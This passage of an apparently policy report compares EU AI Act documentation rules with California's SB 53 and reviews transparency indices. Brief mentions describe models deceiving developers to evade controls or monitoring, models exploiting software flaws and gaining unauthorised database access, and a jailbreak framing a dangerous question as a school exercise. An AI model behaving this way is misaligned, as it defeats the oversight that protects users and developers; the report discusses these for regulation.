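Google objected to publication most directly. In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper on the second draft, it called the public transparency requirements "excessive" and argued that they created security risks and went beyond the Act. The paper names no author, but the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, shows that Google Germany filed it and sent it to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025. In a one-page German version, *AI Act Code of Practice*, sent to members of the Bundestag the same day, Google complained about the sprawling list of information that companies would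 have to publish.

Two more unsigned papers come from Microsoft: *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) records that Microsoft Deutschland sent them to the economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. Neither paper mentions publication. Microsoft's trade-secret objections concern the documentation for the AI Office and integrators. The drafts only encouraged providers to consider publishing that documentation.

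Much of the industry's case was for giving every reader less documentation. Google objected to detailed figures on parameters, computing power and energy, and Heiber and Torres did not trust the AI Office to keep sensitive files safe. Regulator-only access was a compromise between the industry and the people who wanted publication, and few companies or associations argued for it as an ideal. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, came closest to a principled defence when it proposed different levels of disclosure for authorities, integrators and the public.

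The Commission had removed most of the publication commitments by the time companies had to decide whether to sign. BSA (2025), which represents software makers such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the better protection of trade secrets. Google signed, but in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* it still expressed concern about "requirements that expose trade secrets".

Anthropic took a different position when it announced that it would sign, calling for "public visibility into AI safety and transparency practices". This is much narrower than publishing a model's design or data, but it includes roughly what the deleted provisions covered.

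The two best-known refusals to sign the full Code of Practice are weak evidence that companies object to publication. Kroet (2025) quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan complaining of legal uncertainties and of measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", without naming any. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But the chapter xAI signed contains the Code's conditional commitment to publish summaries, and the Transparency chapter, which it rejected, requires hardly any publication.

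### The Act names the recipients

The legal argument starts from the wording of Article 53. The legislators wrote "publicly available" for the training-content summary, so the natural inference is that they did not want the other documentation published. A code that added the public as a recipient would also give Parliament back some of what it had lost with its database. Padova and Thess argued more generally that the Code should not go beyond "the letter and the scope of the AI Act", and the Commission gave a similar reason for deleting the public transparency provisions.

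Critics have several replies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that the third draft moved away from the Act's "spirit", which is a weak reply to an argument about the Act's wording. The civil society coalition of July 2025 made a stronger argument by citing Article 56 and its provisions on systemic risk. The wording of that article also leaves some room for codes to go beyond the Act's obligations. In the presidency's text of November 2023, codes "shall cover, but not necessarily be limited to" those obligations, and the final version uses "at least".

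The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the law, and most large providers evidently preferred to sign. A company could reasonably object if the convenient way to comply came with duties that the law doesn't contain.

The legal argument is stronger for the Model Documentation Form than for Model Reports. Article 53 lists who is to receive the information in the Form, but there is no such list for the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which Model Reports mainly implement.

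The argument concerns only what a code may require. The EU could amend the Act, and then companies would need other reasons to oppose publication.

### Rivals could copy the design

Suppose the provider of Alder-1 trained forty small models to find the mix of web text, computer code and synthetic data (text that another model generated) that worked best. A rival that reads about the mix in a public document saves the cost of those experiments. The provider cannot take the information back, and a rival that sells nothing in the EU would not have to publish anything in return. Heiber and Torres added that forced disclosure weakens the incentive to invest in such work.

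The information Microsoft wanted to protect included departures from standard architecture, information about each stage of training, and the methods and models used to generate synthetic data. Google added the details of data licensing agreements. These are plausible secrets, since a competitor could use any of them to decide what to do next.

Companies already publish a lot of documentation, which shows that some of it is commercially harmless, but not that every row of the Form is. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI wrote that it had "long published detailed System Cards" covering what its models can do and which risks it had tested for. It presented this as an achievement and did not suggest that publishing them had hurt its business. However, OpenAI chooses what goes into a system card, and can leave out whatever a rival would find useful.

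Companies also suggested ways to make disclosure less harmful. Microsoft proposed describing how architectural choices affect a model's behaviour and capabilities, without explaining how the architecture departs from the standard one. Google recommended "bands or categories" in place of precise counts. Both proposals were for documentation that mostly goes to officials, but they would work at least as well for public documentation, because a buyer comparing Alder-1 with another model has little use for the exact number of parameters.

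### Attackers could use it

If a published Model Report includes a sample output in which Alder-1 answers a dangerous question because the user phrased it as a school exercise, every reader learns a way to bypass the safeguards. Even without samples, disclosing that the safeguards perform worse in certain languages would help attackers decide which languages to try first.

The industry's submissions are less concrete. Google mentioned "compromised model integrity", along with cyber and privacy risks, and Microsoft referred to "information hazards", meaning information that people could use to cause harm. Heiber and Torres worried that releasing intellectual property that unlocks a model's capabilities could help people misuse powerful systems. SIIA, an association of nearly 400 software and information companies, supported model cards but warned that overly rigid transparency requirements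 might expose vulnerabilities.

Advocates of publication mostly accept that some details should stay secret, but they argue that defenders need information too. An attacker may find the school-exercise trick by trying a few hundred prompts, while a hospital that uses Alder-1 might never look for it. A public warning that the safeguards are unreliable for questions framed as teaching material would help the hospital a lot and the attacker less, provided it left out the working prompt.

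Microsoft recommended that the Code recognise "external research, responsible disclosure, and bug bounty programs", in which outsiders look for flaws and report them to the company. These outsiders can work with little documentation, but they would waste less time if they knew what the provider had already tested.

The security argument also applies to regulators. Heiber and Torres pointed out that the AI Office would hold highly sensitive data from many companies, and that the first draft did not set robust security measures for that data. Anyone who broke into the office's files could get unredacted reports on all the leading models at once. If this danger is serious, it is a reason not to send the AI Office unredacted reports, and redacted public summaries would be safer.

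### Firms write more frankly in private

An engineer at Alder-1's provider might want to write that the team does not understand why a safeguard works and is only moderately confident that it will keep working. An official who reads this in a confidential report may respond with questions, but if the report is public, a journalist may quote the sentence out of context and a claimant's lawyer may use it in court. The company's own lawyers will therefore want to remove it. If the provider writes only one document, publication could leave the regulator with the same bland version as the public.

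This argument does not appear in Google's or Microsoft's papers, CCIA Europe's statement on the second draft, or the Chamber's article, perhaps because a company would find it hard to admit that it would be less honest in public. It is still one of the better arguments for restricted access, because it concerns the quality of oversight rather than the provider's commercial interests.

The usual solution is to have two documents, as the Code does for Model Reports, so that the engineer's sentence can stay in the full version. This solves most of the problem, but the two versions have to be consistent. If the full report leaks and is less confident than the public summary, the provider could be accused of misleading the public. To avoid that risk, a cautious lawyer might tone down the doubts in the full report.

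Critics can also question whether providers would be franker with a regulator than with the public. The AI Office can demand changes to a model, so a provider that admits serious doubts to the Office may lose more than one that admits them in a blog post. Frankness depends on what the reader can do with an admission, and restricted documentation still goes to the reader with the most power over the company. The three governments' 2023 plan had no initial sanctions, which would have made it easier for providers to be frank with the authority, but the authority would also have published suspected violations.

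### Published documents become boilerplate

The last argument is that the public would gain little from the documents. The Center for Data Innovation accepted that transparency supports accountability, informed decisions and trust, but argued that publishing everything in a model card would not achieve this for the general public. It found model cards useful for integrators, who can use them to set limits on their own products. Its clearest example of useless disclosure was training data, which most people lack the expertise to interpret. That example is rather easy to accept, since publishing the data itself would go far beyond Parliament's database or the Code's drafts.

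Microsoft added that readers could misinterpret figures such as the computing power used to run a model, because companies have no standard way of tracking and reporting them. Officials, unlike most members of the public, can ask a provider how it arrived at a number.

Once a company's lawyers have approved a sentence for public documentation, such as "we apply rigorous testing appropriate to the level of risk", its staff have an incentive to reuse it for the next model. Other companies may copy it because it has caused no trouble. After a few years, the public documents might be long and similar and contain almost no useful information, yet still take up time that staff could spend testing models. Google complained that drafting and releasing reports every six months would keep "essential personnel away from core business".

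Critics of restriction expect researchers and journalists to interpret public documents for everyone else, and can attribute boilerplate in those documents to loose requirements. Developers can answer a duty to "describe the testing" with stock phrases, but not a duty to state how many hours outside testers spent on the model and how many of their attacks succeeded. Confidential documents can also become boilerplate, particularly if officials rarely ask questions.

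This argument is in some tension with the commercial and security ones, because a document with nothing in it can't help a rival or an attacker. Companies can avoid the contradiction by arguing that a detailed document does harm and a vague one is useless. That works only if no useful level of detail lies in between, and the proposals for bands and descriptions of effects suggest that one does.

### Why integrators get a middle level

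A company that builds a recruitment tool on Alder-1 has legal duties of its own, so it needs information that ordinary users don't. The presidency's text of November 2023 did not require providers to give integrators information that was "already widely available", so a provider could have met part of its duty to integrators by publishing the information.

But integrators also pose a commercial risk. The firm with the recruitment tool may be training its own model, or may switch to a competitor next year. Unlike an official, it can profit directly from what it learns. It therefore makes sense to tell it how to use the model safely but withhold most of the information about how to build one. Microsoft also argued for giving integrators less information because a list of permitted high-risk systems or restricted tasks might confuse them.

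The documentation given to integrators may not stay confidential. The Act covers companies that intend to integrate the model as well as those that already have, which makes it hard to exclude a rival with a plausible product idea. A leak also becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. Suppose 5,000 companies receive Alder-1's documentation, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With thirty authorities and the same risk for each, the chance is about 97%.

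Real leaks aren't independent and nobody knows the true rate, but a provider with thousands of customers should probably expect its competitors to see the integrators' version eventually. Confidentiality agreements still have some value because they let the provider sue a company that leaks. A provider that sends copies only on request also knows who has one. OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* directs customers who want the model documentation to a contact form.

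This weakens the commercial case for keeping the integrators' column from the public. If providers already have to write that column assuming rivals will read it, publishing it would do them little further commercial harm. This argument doesn't apply to the items that only authorities receive.

### What redaction can and cannot fix

Redaction and summaries would meet most of the commercial and security objections. A provider can remove the data mix, the working prompt and the terms of its licences, and still publish the main findings of its risk assessment. It does have to consider whether readers could work out what it removed from the facts that remain. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token. If Alder-1's provider published its 3.0 × 10¹¹ parameters and 1.3 × 10¹³ tokens but redacted the computation, a reader could estimate it at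 about 2.3 × 10²⁵, very close to the true figure. If the provider instead gave the parameter count as a range of 100 to 500 billion, the estimate would run from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵. Google's bands would therefore protect the figure better than redacting the computation alone.

The legal objection, however, applies to a compulsory one-page summary as much as to a full report. The only summaries it does not cover are voluntary ones and those a provider needs to publish to manage a risk. The objection about staff time also remains, since somebody has to prepare the public version and check it against the confidential one.

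Redaction can make published documentation more boilerplate, because the specific details are often the commercially sensitive ones. A provider allowed to remove them can end up publishing mostly general statements. The AI Office could compare the published and unredacted versions and object to excessive cuts, but signatories have not committed to explaining their redactions to it.

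## California's mixed approach: published frameworks and confidential reports

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, whether information about a model is made public depends on its subject. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and a summary of their findings from assessing each new model. They send other information to the state in confidence, mainly reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date.

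SB 53 was the state's second attempt. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the earlier bill went further, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The public would have received redacted versions of developers' records, and the state's Attorney General could have requested the unredacted copies. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security". He then asked three experts to lead a working group on what to do instead.

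### The working group's argument

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) calls its approach "trust but verify". Policy should draw on developers' expertise because they know more about their models than anyone else, but other people need to be able to check what developers say.

The report's main cautionary example is tobacco. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they publicly emphasised doubt. Energy companies did something similar with their climate forecasts. The working group says it isn't attributing the same motives to AI companies. The tobacco case supports independent checking at least as much as publication, since the companies said a great deal in public, much of it misleading. The group accepts this and recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models.

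Bommasani and colleagues prefer disclosure to the public in most cases, because journalists, academics and citizens often notice harms first and governments have limited resources. They name five subjects on which developers disclose too little: data acquisition, safety practices, security practices, testing before release, and the effects of models after release. SB 53 covers safety, security and testing, and a separate California law, AB 2013, covers data acquisition. Apart from serious incidents, SB 53 leaves out effects after release almost entirely, although developers scored worst on that subject in the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, with an average of 15%.

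The group then takes the usual objections to publication and proposes a limit to meet each one:

- Developers can publish what their competitors already know, and give sensitive commercial information to the government if it can keep the information secure.
- They can publish general facts about a risk, but should warn whoever can fix a specific vulnerability before they disclose it more widely.
- The cost should be modest because companies already produce most of the information for their own use.

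The group "strongly" believes that the industry could be more open without yet giving up much security or competitive advantage. That is plausible for the first few disclosures, since some companies make them voluntarily, but it is little evidence of how much more companies could disclose before those losses grew. The test for trade secrets is also hard to apply, because a developer can't be sure what its rivals know, and a state official knows even less.

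In the United States, a duty to publish may raise a First Amendment problem because it compels a company to speak. According to the working group, courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one that calls for highly subjective statements. A release date is clearly factual, but a company's view of how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon seems less so. This might be a reason to let developers describe their methods and conclusions in their own terms rather than the state's.

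For incidents, the group recommends mandatory reports from developers, voluntary reports from users, and a narrow initial definition of an incident so that officials don't receive too many trivial cases. It says the government can keep these reports confidential. The model is aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator. Even mandatory systems can have low compliance, as with the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, so a developer that expects bad publicity for reporting may need some reassurance.

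One of the report's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, also helped draft the EU Code's Transparency chapter, which requires far less public disclosure. The difference is therefore probably due more to what each legislature had asked for than to disagreement among the experts.

### Anthropic's support

In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 into a disclosure bill based on the report. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, uses the working group's slogan. Two months later Anthropic became the first major AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

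Anthropic (2025) gave competition as its main reason. Leading developers, including Anthropic, already published safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily, but as models became more powerful, each company would be more tempted to cut back its safety work and disclosures to keep up with the others. A legal duty that applies to all of them removes that temptation. Anthropic also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

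The company had an interest in the bill, which would make rivals do what it already did and add little to its own burden. But it also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards than the bill required, and said that sharing such information "strengthens rather than weakens our work". This is useful evidence against the commercial objection because the company had a good deal to lose, though it concerns safety testing and not model design or training data.

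### Which developers the law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, sets two thresholds. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

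Alder-1, the invented model from earlier sections, was trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, too few for SB 53 to cover it. The law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer towards the total, so Alder-1 would become a frontier model if its developer used about 7.6 × 10²⁵ more operations to improve it, more than three times the number used in its original training. A model that the law does cover is its successor, Alder-2, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations by a company well above the revenue threshold.

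The working group had warned against thresholds based on company size because small firms can build powerful models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The legislature used a size threshold anyway to avoid burdening smaller firms, but acknowledged in its findings that it might need another law if those firms came to pose catastrophic risks.

SB 53 is also narrow in the risks it covers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

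- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Bias in a recruitment tool falls outside this definition no matter how many applicants it affects, so SB 53 would not help the job applicant described in the case for publication.

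### What developers publish

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned parameters) from theft, and how it manages risks from using models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major company to set out its plan, which covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control.

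Each transparency report covers one model and is due by the time the developer makes that model available to outsiders. Every frontier developer must include the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and general restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card that contains all of this information meets the requirement.

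A developer must issue a new report when it substantially modifies a model. Its published framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the developer has some influence over how often it must report, but readers can see the criterion.

SB 53 lets developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. Readers of Alder-2's report could therefore learn that the developer had removed, for example, a description of how testers got past the safeguards. Signatories of the EU Code, by contrast, don't have to mark gaps in their summaries.

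The law does not require developers to file the unredacted text with the state, so in routine cases California officials read the same redacted document as everyone else. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request the unredacted text, but the law omits this power. The Attorney General would presumably have to rely on general investigative powers to obtain it.

### What goes to the state in confidence

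A transparency report is due only when other people get access to a model. Before releasing a model, a developer may use it internally for months, such as for writing software or doing research, and it may be more powerful than the developer's public models. Large developers therefore send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the Office about.

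According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill required developers to publish risk assessments of internal models, but late amendments replaced this with confidential summaries. The change can be defended because there is no product yet, few outsiders could act on a warning, and a description of an unreleased model's abilities would interest competitors. But the legislature made it at least partly as a concession to opponents.

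Frontier developers of any size must also report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, though the Office has to review only the developers' reports.

The definition leaves out many events that an official might want to hear about early. Theft of Alder-2's weights would be a critical safety incident only if it resulted in death or bodily injury, and the same applies to loss of control over a model. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The only category that doesn't require actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased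 catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Neither event would clearly be reportable unless it involved deception or enormous damage.

California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, internal-use summaries or reports from protected whistleblowers. The Office and the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027 the Office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, which the committee's analysis describes as a public summary. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, the Office may struggle to say anything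 useful without revealing whose models they involved.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with, and publish its own framework, but it doesn't prescribe any tests or say how low a risk must be before release. Under the penalty clause in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a prohibited false statement.

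Alder-2's developer might promise in its framework that outside testers will have at least two weeks with each model before release, then cut the testing to three days after a rival announces a launch date. SB 53 sets no general minimum for testing time, so a company that had promised nothing could lawfully do the same. Alder-2's developer, however, would have broken its own framework. If its transparency report also said that testing followed the framework, it would probably have made a false statement as well, which is a separate ground for a penalty.

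The legislature could have made a confidential framework just as binding, but publication lets many more people know what the company promised. Testers who were given only three days can see that the company promised longer, and so can a customer or former employee who hears about it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but any of them can complain to that office. (Outsiders have already alleged breaches of SB 53, which a later section examines.) In the EU, people who learn that a test was shortened often won't know that the provider had promised the AI Office a longer one.

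The rule against false statements covers more than the required documents. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The wording seems broad enough to cover an interview or a confidential summary sent to the state. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a forecast that met both conditions is not a violation if it turns out wrong.

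A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks the law, but the civil penalty under this clause applies only to large developers.

Enforcing promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A competitor whose framework promises "appropriate external testing" could allow three days for it, or even one, without clearly breaking its promise. A company can also replace a two-week promise with a vaguer one, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The publicity may deter some companies. The working group hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers adopt better practices because customers and critics can compare them, but that requires enough readers to notice weak promises and care about them.

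### The EU and California item by item

The table compares SB 53 with the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The first two EU entries apply to signatories with systemic-risk models, and the first two California entries apply to large frontier developers.

| Information | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk framework | AI Office, unredacted; public summary if needed for systemic risk | public, with redactions explained |
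| Risk results for a model | AI Office, in full; public summary on the same condition | public summary; for internal use, a confidential summary to the state |
| Intended uses | authorities and integrators | public |
| Architecture | authorities and integrators | – |
| Computing power for training | AI Office; rounded figure for national authorities | – |
| Energy for training | AI Office and national authorities | – |
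| Training data | public summary; more for integrators, most for authorities | not in SB 53; published under AB 2013 |
| Serious incidents | authorities | Office of Emergency Services; anonymised annual report |

The public learns more under California's rules in the first three rows. An employer considering Alder-2 can read the developer's definition of a dangerous capability and a summary of its test results. A signatory to the EU Code might withhold this information under Measure 10.2 on the ground that publication is unnecessary, but a developer can't do so under California's rules.

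SB 53 does not require developers to give anyone in California the information in the next three rows. The EU collects this information but does not publish it. An AI Office official can therefore compare a developer's claims with the model's architecture and computing power, while a Californian official would have to ask the developer informally or look for a voluntary disclosure. Training data is the only subject on which both jurisdictions require publication, although California does so in another law.

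The missing figure for computing power could cause problems for California, because the law's coverage depends on whether a model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU identifies such models through a notification duty and a public list, and SB 53 has neither. If a developer miscalculates its total or leaves out some fine-tuning, and so says nothing, it looks the same to outsiders as a company the law doesn't cover. The statute does require the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual advice on the definitions, how easily outsiders can verify who falls under them.

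When a model is covered by both California's and the EU's rules, people in the EU can also learn about its risks from the documents that California requires the developer to publish online. Their publication makes it harder for the developer to argue that a comparable European summary would reveal trade secrets. These benefits don't extend to models such as Alder-1 that fall between the two computing thresholds.

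### Too little substance, or too much paperwork

Some critics consider disclosure without safety standards too weak. The committee's analysis calls the bill "very light-touch" and says it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A large developer could comply even if it set its threshold for dangerous capabilities so high that no model ever reached it, as long as it published the threshold clearly and followed it.

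Late changes also removed much of the outside pressure in the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee lists the changes, including these:

- Legislators dropped annual independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
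- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The smaller penalty, $1 million per violation, is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue and is trivial for the biggest companies. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a state lawsuit would bring publicity, but $1 million seems very unlikely to decide whether a company delays a major release.

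In the Alder-2 example, the change for contractors means that the outside testers don't have the new protections, although they are the people best placed to report that they had three days instead of two weeks. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaints about the narrower eligibility.

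Supporters reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. Ziosi and her co-authors write that rules made too early may entrench ineffective methods, but that waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, SB 53 should produce the evidence for later rules. That is a fair answer if somebody acts on the evidence, but the law does not let any agency turn what it learns into safety standards, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, and Anthropic also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

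Companies may also treat the filings as a formality. Bommasani and colleagues discuss this as "transparency washing", the pursuit of openness that leads to no real improvement, and recommend a concrete plan for analysing what developers disclose, which SB 53 lacks. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the statute doesn't expressly require any official to read the published frameworks or transparency reports. The law also has no common form like the EU's, so two companies can summarise similar tests in ways that readers can't compare. The largest developers already published much of this voluntarily, so some may have needed to change very little. The law still prevents them from quietly stopping, which was Anthropic's argument for it.

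Audits would partly answer both criticisms, because an auditor could check whether a company kept its promises and report any that lacked substance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained that the 2030 start date would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Audits have since returned in other legislation. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports new laws that the governor's office describes as the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI. These audits would make up for the loss of SB 53's audit requirement only if they also examined whether developers follow their published frameworks.

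Business groups thought even the amended bill asked too much. In a joint letter reproduced by the committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also wanted companies to be able to omit confidential information without justifying the redactions. That would save work, but readers could no longer tell a short report from a heavily cut one. Their warning that hackers might target the summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services is more serious, and resembles the earlier concern about the AI Office's files. The law addresses this risk by limiting access to staff with a specific need to know.

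The groups' best argument was that the law should apply based on the risk of the model instead of the size of the company, and they quoted the working group to argue against the revenue threshold. This is an argument for covering more developers, which is a little odd in a letter that otherwise asks for less regulation.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act follows broadly the same model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

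In September 2025, the committee compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE bill, which was still waiting for the governor's decision. At that stage, RAISE gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It also protected contractors as well as employees and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It did not require a transparency report for each model.

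The federal government seems to have had no equivalent law by November 2026, when Ziosi described it as still grappling with similar questions. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a model for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the law, the Office of Emergency Services can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least as strict. SB 53 also gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, with no condition about strictness, so a weaker federal law could end California's publication duties if Congress chose to override the states. The working group's history of tobacco regulation includes a precedent, in which weak federal rules on warning labels overrode stronger state efforts.

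## Do developers publish when they are only encouraged to?

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it expected competition to reduce voluntary disclosure over time. The EU relies on voluntary disclosure to make most model documentation public, since the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing it. A legal duty to publish would add little if developers would release most of this information anyway, but otherwise the public goes without it.

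Since 2023, researchers have scored what developers publish, so what companies did before the Code is fairly well documented. There is much less evidence from August 2025 onward.

### Stanford's scores in 2023

The day after Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act, Bommasani and colleagues published a test of how far developers already met them. They found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in Parliament's text and kept the 12 that they could judge from public information. These covered data (three requirements), computing power (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three). Two researchers independently scored each of ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum total of 48, and the whole team then settled the final scores.

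Only Hugging Face and BigScience, which had built an open model together, reached 36 points, or 75%. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored fewer than 12. Scores also varied by subject. EleutherAI, which released its model openly, scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing power, while Google, which kept its PaLM 2 model closed, scored 11 out of 12 on deployment.

Many providers scored 0 or 1 on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. Parliament's text required providers to explain which risks they had failed to mitigate and why, but none did. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset, citing competition and safety.

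Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face/BigScience's scores on each requirement gives 42 points out of 48. The researchers concluded that companies could feasibly comply. The combined score does show that few of the items were impossible to publish, but the two providers had different strengths because they had different incentives. A company that sells access to a closed model has to write usage rules for its customers, and an open research project has little to lose by describing its data. Neither provider had shown that it would willingly do both.

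### Three editions of the index

Several of the same researchers then started the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses broader criteria. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. For example, a company gets a point for disclosing how much computing power the final training run took. Two researchers score each indicator independently, and companies can contest the result before publication.

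| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | seven companies; researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Scores rose in 2024, including those of all eight developers that had also been in the first edition, but much of the rise may reflect a change in method. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to report on all 100 indicators, whereas in the first edition the researchers had searched for the information themselves. Companies could add facts that they had never published, and on average they disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators. If every one of those disclosures earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41,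 only slightly above the 2023 figure.

So most of the improvement came from companies answering 100 specific questions from researchers who were about to publish a ranking. That puts much more pressure on companies to disclose than the Code's sentence encouraging them to publish.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret because the indicators changed. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 55 of the 100 indicators were new that year and only nine stayed the same. Several indicators became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other indicators became easier, such as those that ask for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

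The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered with scores between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for a good part of the fall.

When disclosure is voluntary, a company can stop at any time. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, so some of the decline in scores reflects a real drop in disclosure. The researchers may also have missed some information when companies stopped submitting their own reports. Mistral's score fell by 37 points after it stopped, although Anthropic's fell by only five after it did the same.

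The trend between editions is therefore unreliable, but the weak subjects have hardly changed. In 2023, companies scored 17% on computing power and on the labour behind training data, and 11% on the model's impact. In 2024, the persistent gaps included copyright status, access to data, data labour and impact. These were the lowest and highest subjects among those that the researchers highlighted in 2025:

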